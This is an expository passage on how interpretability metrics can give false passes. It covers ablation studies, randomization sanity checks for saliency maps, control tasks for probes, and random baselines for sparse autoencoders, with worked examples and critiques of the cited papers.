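Researchers also use ablation to question a metric directly. To argue that language models process language as people do, researchers often record brain activity while people listen to speech or watch films, then predict the recordings from a model's internal representations of the same words. They use the accuracy of the prediction as a metric of how brain-like the model is. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested this metric on three sets of recordings and six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

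One part of the test removes information about a single linguistic process from the representations, for example how surprising each word is or where a phrase ends. Jia calls this mechanism stripping. For a stripped mechanism *M* and a part of the brain data *T*, the loss is:

Δ(*M*, *T*) = score before stripping − score after stripping

Stripping may simply make the representations worse at everything, so the loss on the matching data has to exceed the average loss on the other data:

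specificity = Δ(*M*, *T*) − average of Δ(*M*, *T*′) over all other *T*′

If removing phrase boundaries costs 0.05 on the data related to phrase boundaries and 0.04 on average elsewhere, specificity is only 0.01.

Of 4,320 losses, 2,710 were above zero, which might look like good evidence that the mechanisms matter. The averages show otherwise.

| Recordings | Mean score before stripping | After | Loss |
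|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank | 0.021 | 0.055 | −0.034 |
| MEG-MASC | 0.000 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| Podcast ECoG | −0.014 | −0.138 | 0.124 |

Stripping improved the predictions on the first set. On the second and third sets, the representations had predicted nothing before stripping, so stripping couldn't have removed a successful prediction.

Jia also ran 300 pairwise checks for a double dissociation, and one passed. Jia doesn't count it as evidence of a specific mechanism, because the framework also requires that the original prediction beat every control, that the model reproduce the pattern of relations between brain areas, and that the result hold across recordings. No prediction met the first condition, because in all 414 comparisons a simple baseline or a control did at least as well as the real representations. The controls included random features of the same size and the model's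 own features shifted in time so that they lined up with the wrong words. Even without these rules, one pass in 300 would be weak evidence, because about 15 independent checks would pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The stripping result is less informative than it sounds because, under the rules, no mechanism could pass once the predictions had failed, however selective its loss. Jia planted an artificial signal that passed every stage, which shows that the procedure can succeed. But that signal's prediction score was 0.987, far above anything in the real data, so this doesn't show that the procedure would detect a weak effect. The more useful finding is that a model's features can predict brain activity about as well when they belong to the wrong words as when they belong to the right ones, so a positive score alone is poor evidence of brain-like processing. Larger models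 might do better.

### Compensation by other components

An ablation can also do too little damage, because later components may compensate for the one removed. This can happen without any retraining and within the same forward pass. Researchers call it the *hydra effect*.

Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later one adds 1, for a total of 4. If the later component adds 3 points once the first is removed, the total falls only to 3. The measured loss is then 1 point, even though the first component normally supplies 3. Hanna and colleagues note that some components also lower the right answer's score. If one of these becomes less active after the ablation, that also hides part of the loss.

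If a score holds after an ablation, there are two possible explanations. The metric may not depend on the capability, which would be a false pass, or the model may still have the capability because another component took over. To decide between them, researchers can test the capability in a different way or also ablate the likely substitutes. They can also hold later components at the values they had before the ablation, so that those components can't compensate. This shows what the ablated component contributes directly, but not how the damaged model would behave.

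Other components are more likely to compensate for a removed part when many of them contribute to the same function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablated parts of models and sorted the resulting text by type of aphasia. It found highly specific disruptions, but also describes the models as having a "densely entangled, distributed architecture". Studies of patients have a similar problem, since a brain may reorganise after an injury.

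### Using the metric to find the components

The result is circular if researchers use the metric they are testing to choose which components to remove. Suppose they rank units by their effect on the reading-test score, remove the top 1 per cent, and see the score collapse. The collapse is expected, because they chose the units for that effect. Neuroscientists call this kind of mistake "double dipping".

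Using new items for the second step guards against units that seemed important by chance, but not against shortcuts. If the model passes the reading test by picking the longest answer, the ranking will find units that compare lengths. Removing them will lower the score on new items too, as long as the longest answer is still usually right, and the researchers will mistake the shortcut for reading.

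Researchers need to choose which components to remove using material that doesn't share the metric's weaknesses. AlKhamissi and colleagues used sentences and made-up words, which have no answer options, and tested the damaged models on separate benchmarks. Han and colleagues found neurons on one task and measured the damage on others. For the reading test, researchers could compare activations on normal and scrambled passages presented without questions. If removing the units this identifies leaves the model unable to summarise a passage but hardly changes its score on the reading test, the test has a problem.

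## Randomization tests for saliency maps

In a randomization test, researchers destroy everything a model has learned, rather than removing chosen parts as in ablation. They then check whether a score or an explanation method still gives the same result. The best-known tests of this kind concern saliency maps, pictures meant to show which pixels of an image mattered to a model's answer. Researchers also use these tests on sparse autoencoders and probes, which are tools for studying a model's internal state.

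### From gradients to pictures

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. If *S* is the score for one label and *x* is the image, the simplest saliency map is the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

The map has one number for each input value, and that number is how fast the score changes as the value rises. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes *S* = 3*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. Its map is the gradient, (3, −0.5), so changing the first input moves the score six times as much as changing the second by the same amount. These numbers are also the model's weights, so changing the weights would change the map.

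A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and therefore three gradients. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to reduce them to one number by taking the largest absolute value. Gradients of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.3, so the saliency map no longer shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

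Plain gradient maps look noisy, and researchers have invented many alternatives:

- *Gradient-times-input* multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients over a series of images, from a blank one to the full one, and then also multiplies by the pixel values.
- *Guided Backpropagation* calculates the gradient backwards through the network, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero when its input is negative.
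- *GradCAM* uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions.
- *Guided GradCAM* multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

For an ordinary classifier, nobody knows what the correct map is, so people often judged saliency methods by eye. A map that outlines the bird in a photo of a bird looks like a good explanation. The metric is how sensible the map looks, and the target capability is showing what the trained model relies on. A false pass is a map that looks sensible but doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

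### Two ways to destroy what a model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that look for false passes. The first replaces a network's weights with random ones. A random network knows nothing about birds, so if a method draws the same bird for the random network and the trained one, its map can't show what the trained network learned. The test works like this:

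1. Make a saliency map for the trained network.
2. Randomize the layer nearest the output and make a new map.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. This is *cascading randomization*.
4. In a separate experiment, randomize one layer at a time and leave all the others as they were.
5. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The cascade had 17 stages for Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues also used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

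The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may have the label 2. The researchers trained networks on the shuffled data until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network can only memorize the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps are the same for both networks can't be explaining how the images relate to their true labels.

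### Measuring the change

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures:

- *Spearman rank correlation* ranks the pixels in each map by their values. It is 1 if the two maps put them in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.
- The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the covariance of the values.
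- The last measure correlates histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

To see what a low value looks like, they compared random noise with real maps for 50 photos. On average, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

### Which methods passed

The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test on every network because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network, so a doctor checking that the network looked at the right bones would have been equally reassured by either map.

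The result was less extreme with shuffled labels. The Guided Backpropagation map changed, but it still marked most of the digit as important. This result is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that some methods are independent of the training data.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave a mixed result. To the eye, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An invented example with five pixels shows how this can happen:

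| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, trained network | 1 | −2 | 6 | −8 | 10 |
| Product, random network | 1 | 2 | −6 | 8 | 10 |

The two products have a rank correlation of exactly 0 when their signs are kept and 1 when the signs are dropped, because they are then identical. Bright pixels dominate both maps whatever the network has learned, because the method multiplies by brightness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication copies the structure of the input into the map, and adds that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

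Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on whether the signs count. They should count if the user sees them, for example as two colours. If the user sees only absolute values, the map is misleading even though the underlying values have changed.

### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no training and no model, so its output can't explain a classifier's decision, but some saliency maps looked strikingly like it. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had failed the first test.

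Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolutional layer to explain why saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The network applies the same 3 × 3 filter everywhere in the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map. This happens with random filter weights too. They only suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks.

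An edge detector, like the longest-answer program, is a false pass that doesn't show how any particular method works. The randomization test provides evidence of how Guided Backpropagation works.

### Changing the task

The randomization test is itself a metric that scores a saliency method by how much its maps change, so it can produce false passes and false fails.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Guided Backpropagation's result may be a false fail. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. The similarity between the two maps could then come from the images and not be evidence about the method. The same could happen with ImageNet, where most photos have one object near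 the centre.

They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one doesn't:

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to say whether anything was missing.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a ring or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another had to name the digit.
- In the third, they put two ImageNet photos together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five objects, which included the espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon.

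In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the third task, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photos. The tasks also give an independent basis for judging the maps, since a network can't do well on them without using the right object. The plain gradient did as well as Guided Backpropagation.

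To formalise the argument, Yona and Greenfeld define the effect of training on the map for an image *x* as an average over tasks:

Λ(*x*) = Σ_t [*S*(*x*; *M*_t) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

Here *S*(*x*; *M*) is the saliency map for image *x* and model *M*, *M*_t is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is a random network, and Pr(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the image came from task *t*. Suppose the first task is ordinary digit recognition and the second is detecting whether half of a digit is missing. If the tasks are equally common and half the digits in the second are cut in half, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the first task, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If Guided Backpropagation gives a difference of 0 on the first task and *D* on the second, the effect is *D*/3.

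The effect isn't zero, which refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on the model. But its size depends on the choice of tasks. Someone debugging an ordinary digit classifier still faces the first task, where trained and random networks give nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example pictures and compare only two methods. Their experiments are good evidence against rejecting Guided Backpropagation for every purpose, but they only weakly support using it on ordinary photos.

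The results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three systems that find objects in photos and draw boxes around them. They scored the change in each map by eye, on a scale that goes up to 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5.

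EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nowhere to remove negative values and gives the plain gradient. Its high score on that model is therefore the gradient's score. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern moved. The scores come from only 15 detections. The paper is also inconsistent about Faster R-CNN, which fails according to the captions but passes according to the text.

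### What remains after randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a disagreement between occlusion tests and randomization tests of saliency maps. In an occlusion test, researchers replace the regions that a map marks as most important with blurred copies and see how far the label's score falls. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the label's score back through the network by fixed rules, did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. But those three methods all beat Guided Backpropagation on the randomization test.

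They argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. They write the network as

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(φ(*x*), θ)

where φ is the untouched lower part, *g* is the upper part and θ stands for its random weights. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of *g* can make the whole network respond to it. A faithful map must therefore mark that pixel as unimportant both before and after randomization. In their example, they kept the first 12 layers of the classifier VGG-16 and randomized the rest. The grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant in the LRP maps, while hats and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

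Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove a result that applies here. If the large inputs together push the unit up, the probability that the small ones push it up even more is at most about 3 per cent:

½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

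So the parts of an image that strongly activate the lower layers probably still dominate after the upper layers become random.

Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of one such network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

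These arguments explain why maps change little in the early stages of the cascade. They are less convincing about its end, where no trained layer remains and Guided Backpropagation still gave nearly the same map. The occlusion result is also incomplete because the comparison did not include an edge detector. Blurring an object's edges probably hurts most classifiers, so an edge detector might also have done well without reflecting any particular model.

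Binder and colleagues accept that a saliency map should change when the model does. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Noise passes the test

Their other argument concerns methods that score too well. Leaving out a factor for the averages, SSIM for two patches *A* and *B* is

(2σ_AB + *C*) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

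where σ_AB is the covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result.

Noise can also make a bad method look better. If a method draws the same edges for every network, the variances of any two maps and their covariance are all equal, so SSIM is 1. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the edges, doubles each variance but leaves the covariance the same, so SSIM falls to about 0.5. The method then appears to respond to the model, although only the noise has changed.

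The gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient map may change after randomization because it depends on what the network learned, or partly because it is noisy. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a second network on the same data from different starting weights and compare the two networks' maps. Rerunning the method on the same network wouldn't help, because it gives the same gradient each time. If the two trained networks' maps differ as much as those of a trained and a random network, the change after randomization is poor evidence that the map shows what the network learned. However, the trained networks' maps might also differ because the networks rely on different pixels.

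Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. If a map is the same for a trained network and a fully random one, it can't help anyone tell the two apart on that image. A map that changes may be a good explanation, a bad one or pure noise, so passing is at most a necessary condition for a good explanation.

Designers can also build a saliency method to pass the randomization tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds *competition among labels* to gradient-times-input and LRP. This change uses the gradients of all the labels and sets features it treats as irrelevant to zero. The changed methods pass. The paper says only that their maps are "possibly" better, and a pass can't support a stronger claim.

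### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first reduces noise by adding slight random changes to an image, usually 50 times, and averaging the resulting maps before comparing them. It also randomizes the model from the bottom layer upwards, so that no randomized layer receives input from trained layers below it. Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains part of the original differences but apparently not most of them.

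The second repair drops the similarity measure. It sorts the values in a map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins:

ξ = −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i

Here *p*_i is the share of values in bin *i*. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

*q* = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) ÷ ξ_trained

With four bins, a trained network's map might have 70% of its values in one bin and 10% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's map has a quarter of its values in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and *q* is about 0.47. A method that always returns noise produces maps with the same entropy for both networks, so its *q* is 0.

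In the experiments, random maps scored lower than on the original test, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked slightly below them. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no, but that none does well in absolute terms.

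They also checked how reliable the tests are, by seeing whether results hold up under minor disturbances and change under serious ones. The noise-reducing and entropy versions score only slightly higher than the original test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original averages 0.61 over 16 combinations of data, network and saliency method, the noise-reducing version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65.

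The entropy version also has its own kind of false pass, because entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in a map. If a method passes, scrambling the pixels of all its maps in the same order leaves the entropy and the score unchanged, even though the maps now highlight the wrong parts of the image.

The 2018 procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a classifier designed to show how each patch of an image contributes. Randomizing the layers from the output downwards changed the maps a great deal, as measured by rank and Pearson correlations. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right patches.

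To check that, researchers need images with a known answer, like the pairs made by Yona and Greenfeld. A noise map would spread its values over the espresso and the baboon alike, and a scrambled map would usually miss the espresso. Both maps would fail this check, even though they change when the network changes.

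## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits

Saliency maps concern the input, but researchers who study language models more often want to know what a model represents in its internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each token. The tools for studying this state have their own scores, but a network that has learned nothing can also score well. Researchers therefore compare the score with that of a *null model*, a version of the system without the content they are looking for.

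### Control tasks for probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal state. For example, they might give it the numbers the model computes for each word in a text and train it to tell nouns from verbs. If it does well on new text, they may conclude that the model represents parts of speech.

But the probe could also have memorised the answers, which would make its high accuracy a false pass. The internal state usually reveals which word the model is processing, so a powerful enough probe can learn word by word that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the model doesn't group words by part of speech.

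John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the *control task*. Researchers give every word an arbitrary label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so that "table" might always be in class 7 and "eat" in class 2. The model can't have learned these classes, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

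selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

Suppose two probes both label 95 per cent of words with the correct part of speech. If one scores 90 per cent on the control task and the other 60 per cent, their selectivities are 5 and 35 points. The second probe provides much better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because the first could have memorised nearly all the labels.

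Shuffling the labels separately for each sentence would be a weaker check. "Table" would be in class 7 in one sentence and class 2 in the next, so even a very powerful probe would have nothing to memorise and would do badly.

Selectivity doesn't show where in the network the structure comes from. A language model starts with an *embedding* for each token, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. If the embeddings already group nouns together, a probe on the last layer may be highly selective even if the layers in between added nothing. To find out what those layers contribute, researchers have to change the network instead of the labels.

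### How sparse autoencoders work

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to describe another network's internal state using a few items from a long list. For example, the language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token in its internal state. An autoencoder for it might have 73,728 items, called *latents*, each with its own direction in the space of those numbers. For each token, perhaps 160 latents are active, and the autoencoder adds up their directions to rebuild the internal state:

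*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the internal state, *z*_j is how active latent *j* is, *d*_j is its direction and *b* is a constant. The *encoder* calculates each *z*_j from *x*, and the *decoder* contains the directions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept the model has learned, such as legal terms.

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. *Explained variance* measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the internal state:

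explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of *x*)

It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the average.

The *automatic interpretability score* measures how well a language model can describe a latent. The model reads passages in which the latent is active and writes a short description, such as "words for measurements". A language model then predicts from the description alone whether the latent is active in other passages, and the score is based on how often these predictions are correct.

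### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on anything the language model has learned. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also published copies from before training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on four altered versions:

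- In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- The third was the model as it was before training.
- The fourth, the noise control, was the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurred. The same word therefore never had the same embedding twice.

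Each latent's score measured how well a language model could judge, from the latent's description, whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Explained variance was also more similar between trained and randomized networks than between either and the noise control. In the smallest models, the randomized networks had relatively low interpretability scores, but the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models got bigger.

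The randomized networks' high scores are accurate as measures of the descriptions. If a latent is active only on the word "the", a description that says so is correct, and predictions based on it should be right. The false pass comes from then inferring that a describable latent shows something the language model has learned.

Heap and colleagues expected latents from random networks to be simpler, so they also calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. This entropy is 0 if the latent is active on only one token. In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

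Entropy therefore separates trained from random networks where the interpretability score doesn't, but it wrongly passes the noise control. That control had high entropy at every layer because its latents couldn't respond consistently to any particular word. Using both scores together helps, since the noise control fails on interpretability and the random networks fail on entropy.

### Why a random network keeps structure

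Language is sparse in the sense that any passage involves only a few of the things people can talk about. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most of the numbers in *z* are zero. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but *z* is the same, so the result is still a sum of a few directions. An autoencoder can look for them just as in a trained network.

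Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues put artificial data through a small random network with such steps and found that its outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and the experiments don't show which matters more in language models.

### Results that favour trained networks

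Two earlier results seem to conflict with this. Heap and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and others found in 2023 that interpretability scores did distinguish a trained single-layer language model from a random one, which fits Heap and colleagues' own results for small models. Adam Karvonen and others found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare in the way that word meanings are. A knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network that merely preserves its input wouldn't isolate it.

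Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared a trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with its untrained version in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for autoencoders. The interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model, but *sparse probing* separated the two clearly. In sparse probing, researchers pick the latent that differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as biographies of nurses and biographies of other people, and train a probe on that latent alone.

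The difference may be due more to the language models than to the autoencoders. A probe on the whole internal state, without any autoencoder, was correct 94 per cent of the time for the trained model and 84 per cent for the untrained one. The trained model's state holds more accessible information, so almost any way of reading it should score higher. The untrained model was also an easier null model to beat, because Heap and colleagues had found that it resembled the trained model less than did networks whose random weights matched the trained weights in size.

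Another test in *SAEBench*, *targeted probe perturbation*, gave the untrained model the higher score. Researchers train a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then switch off the few latents that matter most to one class and see how far each probe's accuracy falls:

score = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If accuracy falls by 25 points for dentists and by 2 points for other professions, the score is 23 points. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder keeps the classes in separate latents.

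Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the untrained model's higher score, because they designed the test to compare autoencoders for the same language model, and because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. These are good reasons not to compare the scores, but they don't explain the result. A probe that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which should reduce the untrained model's score. Perhaps an untrained network represents dentists only through a few telltale words, so switching off a few latents removes that information, while a trained network represents them in many overlapping ways.

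### Autoencoders that miss known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data so that the true features would be known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, and measured the cosine between each true feature and the closest decoder direction. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same.

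When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for every data point, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the other three failed even though the data contained enough information to find them.

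In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. The autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. TopK recovered 43 per cent.

The feature frequencies explain much of this gap. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain a lot of variance without recovering most of the features, which is a clear false pass for explained variance as a measure of feature recovery. The rarest features are active only about three times in a million data points, so it's less clear in this version how many of them any method could have found.

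### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and randomized part of the autoencoder. They compared a normal autoencoder with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, which can change in training as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder again learns freely.
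- The *frozen encoder* compares the internal state with random directions to decide when each latent is active. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The paper concludes that its baselines match normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 for the baseline against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability score also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, although the paper's main text gives 0.88 for that baseline.

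The following results are for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the normal autoencoder on every measure. Across three model layers, two kinds of autoencoder and all the baselines, the normal autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the baselines match the normal autoencoder is therefore too strong, though the probing differences are often small.

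The interpretability and probing scores depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder baseline still has an encoder trained on 500 million tokens, so a good score on these tests doesn't come from a random system. The frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer null model for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

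Karvonen and colleagues probed individual numbers of the internal state, without an autoencoder, and got about 0.65 on the same layer of the same model. The frozen encoder, at 0.638, is therefore no better than having no autoencoder, and the normal autoencoder, at 0.721, improves on that baseline by about 0.07. The frozen decoder gets more than half of this improvement. Sparse probing thus clearly separates trained from untrained language models but only weakly separates normal autoencoders from partly random ones.

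### Edits that change nothing

Causal editing tests whether changing some latents changes one fact without changing others. Researchers copy selected latents for "Tokyo" into the model's internal state for "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

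An edit that did nothing would fail the first part of the editing test and pass the second, so it would score about 0.5. Systems that always give the same answer pose a similar problem. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0 and a probing score equal to guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the normal autoencoder. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the frozen decoder scored 0.493 and the normal BatchTopK autoencoder 0.512. The scores are close because editing hardly works with either autoencoder, so they are poor evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

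The middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because editing works there. The frozen decoder scores 0.554, so its gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the normal autoencoder's. The claim that a random baseline matches a normal autoencoder on editing therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder.

### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

An obvious objection is that a decoder whose directions keep a cosine of 0.8 with their random start can still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues reply with a calculation. They treat a latent as able to represent a feature only if the feature lies within the region that its direction can reach. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is at most

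73,728 × exp(−2304 × 0.8² ÷ 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

The soft-frozen decoder must therefore, in their view, succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions with tiny adjustments.

The calculation shows that no latent can line up exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment is possible. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

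where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. Training can choose *u* freely. If it points *u* at a feature that is at right angles to *r*, the latent's cosine with that feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. An increase from 0.09 to more than 0.6 isn't a tiny adjustment.

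Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which help to test the objection. In the table below, the second column gives the largest share of the direction that training can choose, like the 0.6 above. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Learnable part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
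| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They point out that editing stays high even at 0.95. But going from 0.95 to completely frozen lowers editing by 0.119 and explained variance by 0.261, much more than the earlier steps do. A small learned part makes most of the difference, which supports the objection. So the soft-frozen decoder's high editing score is weak evidence that editing works with random directions.

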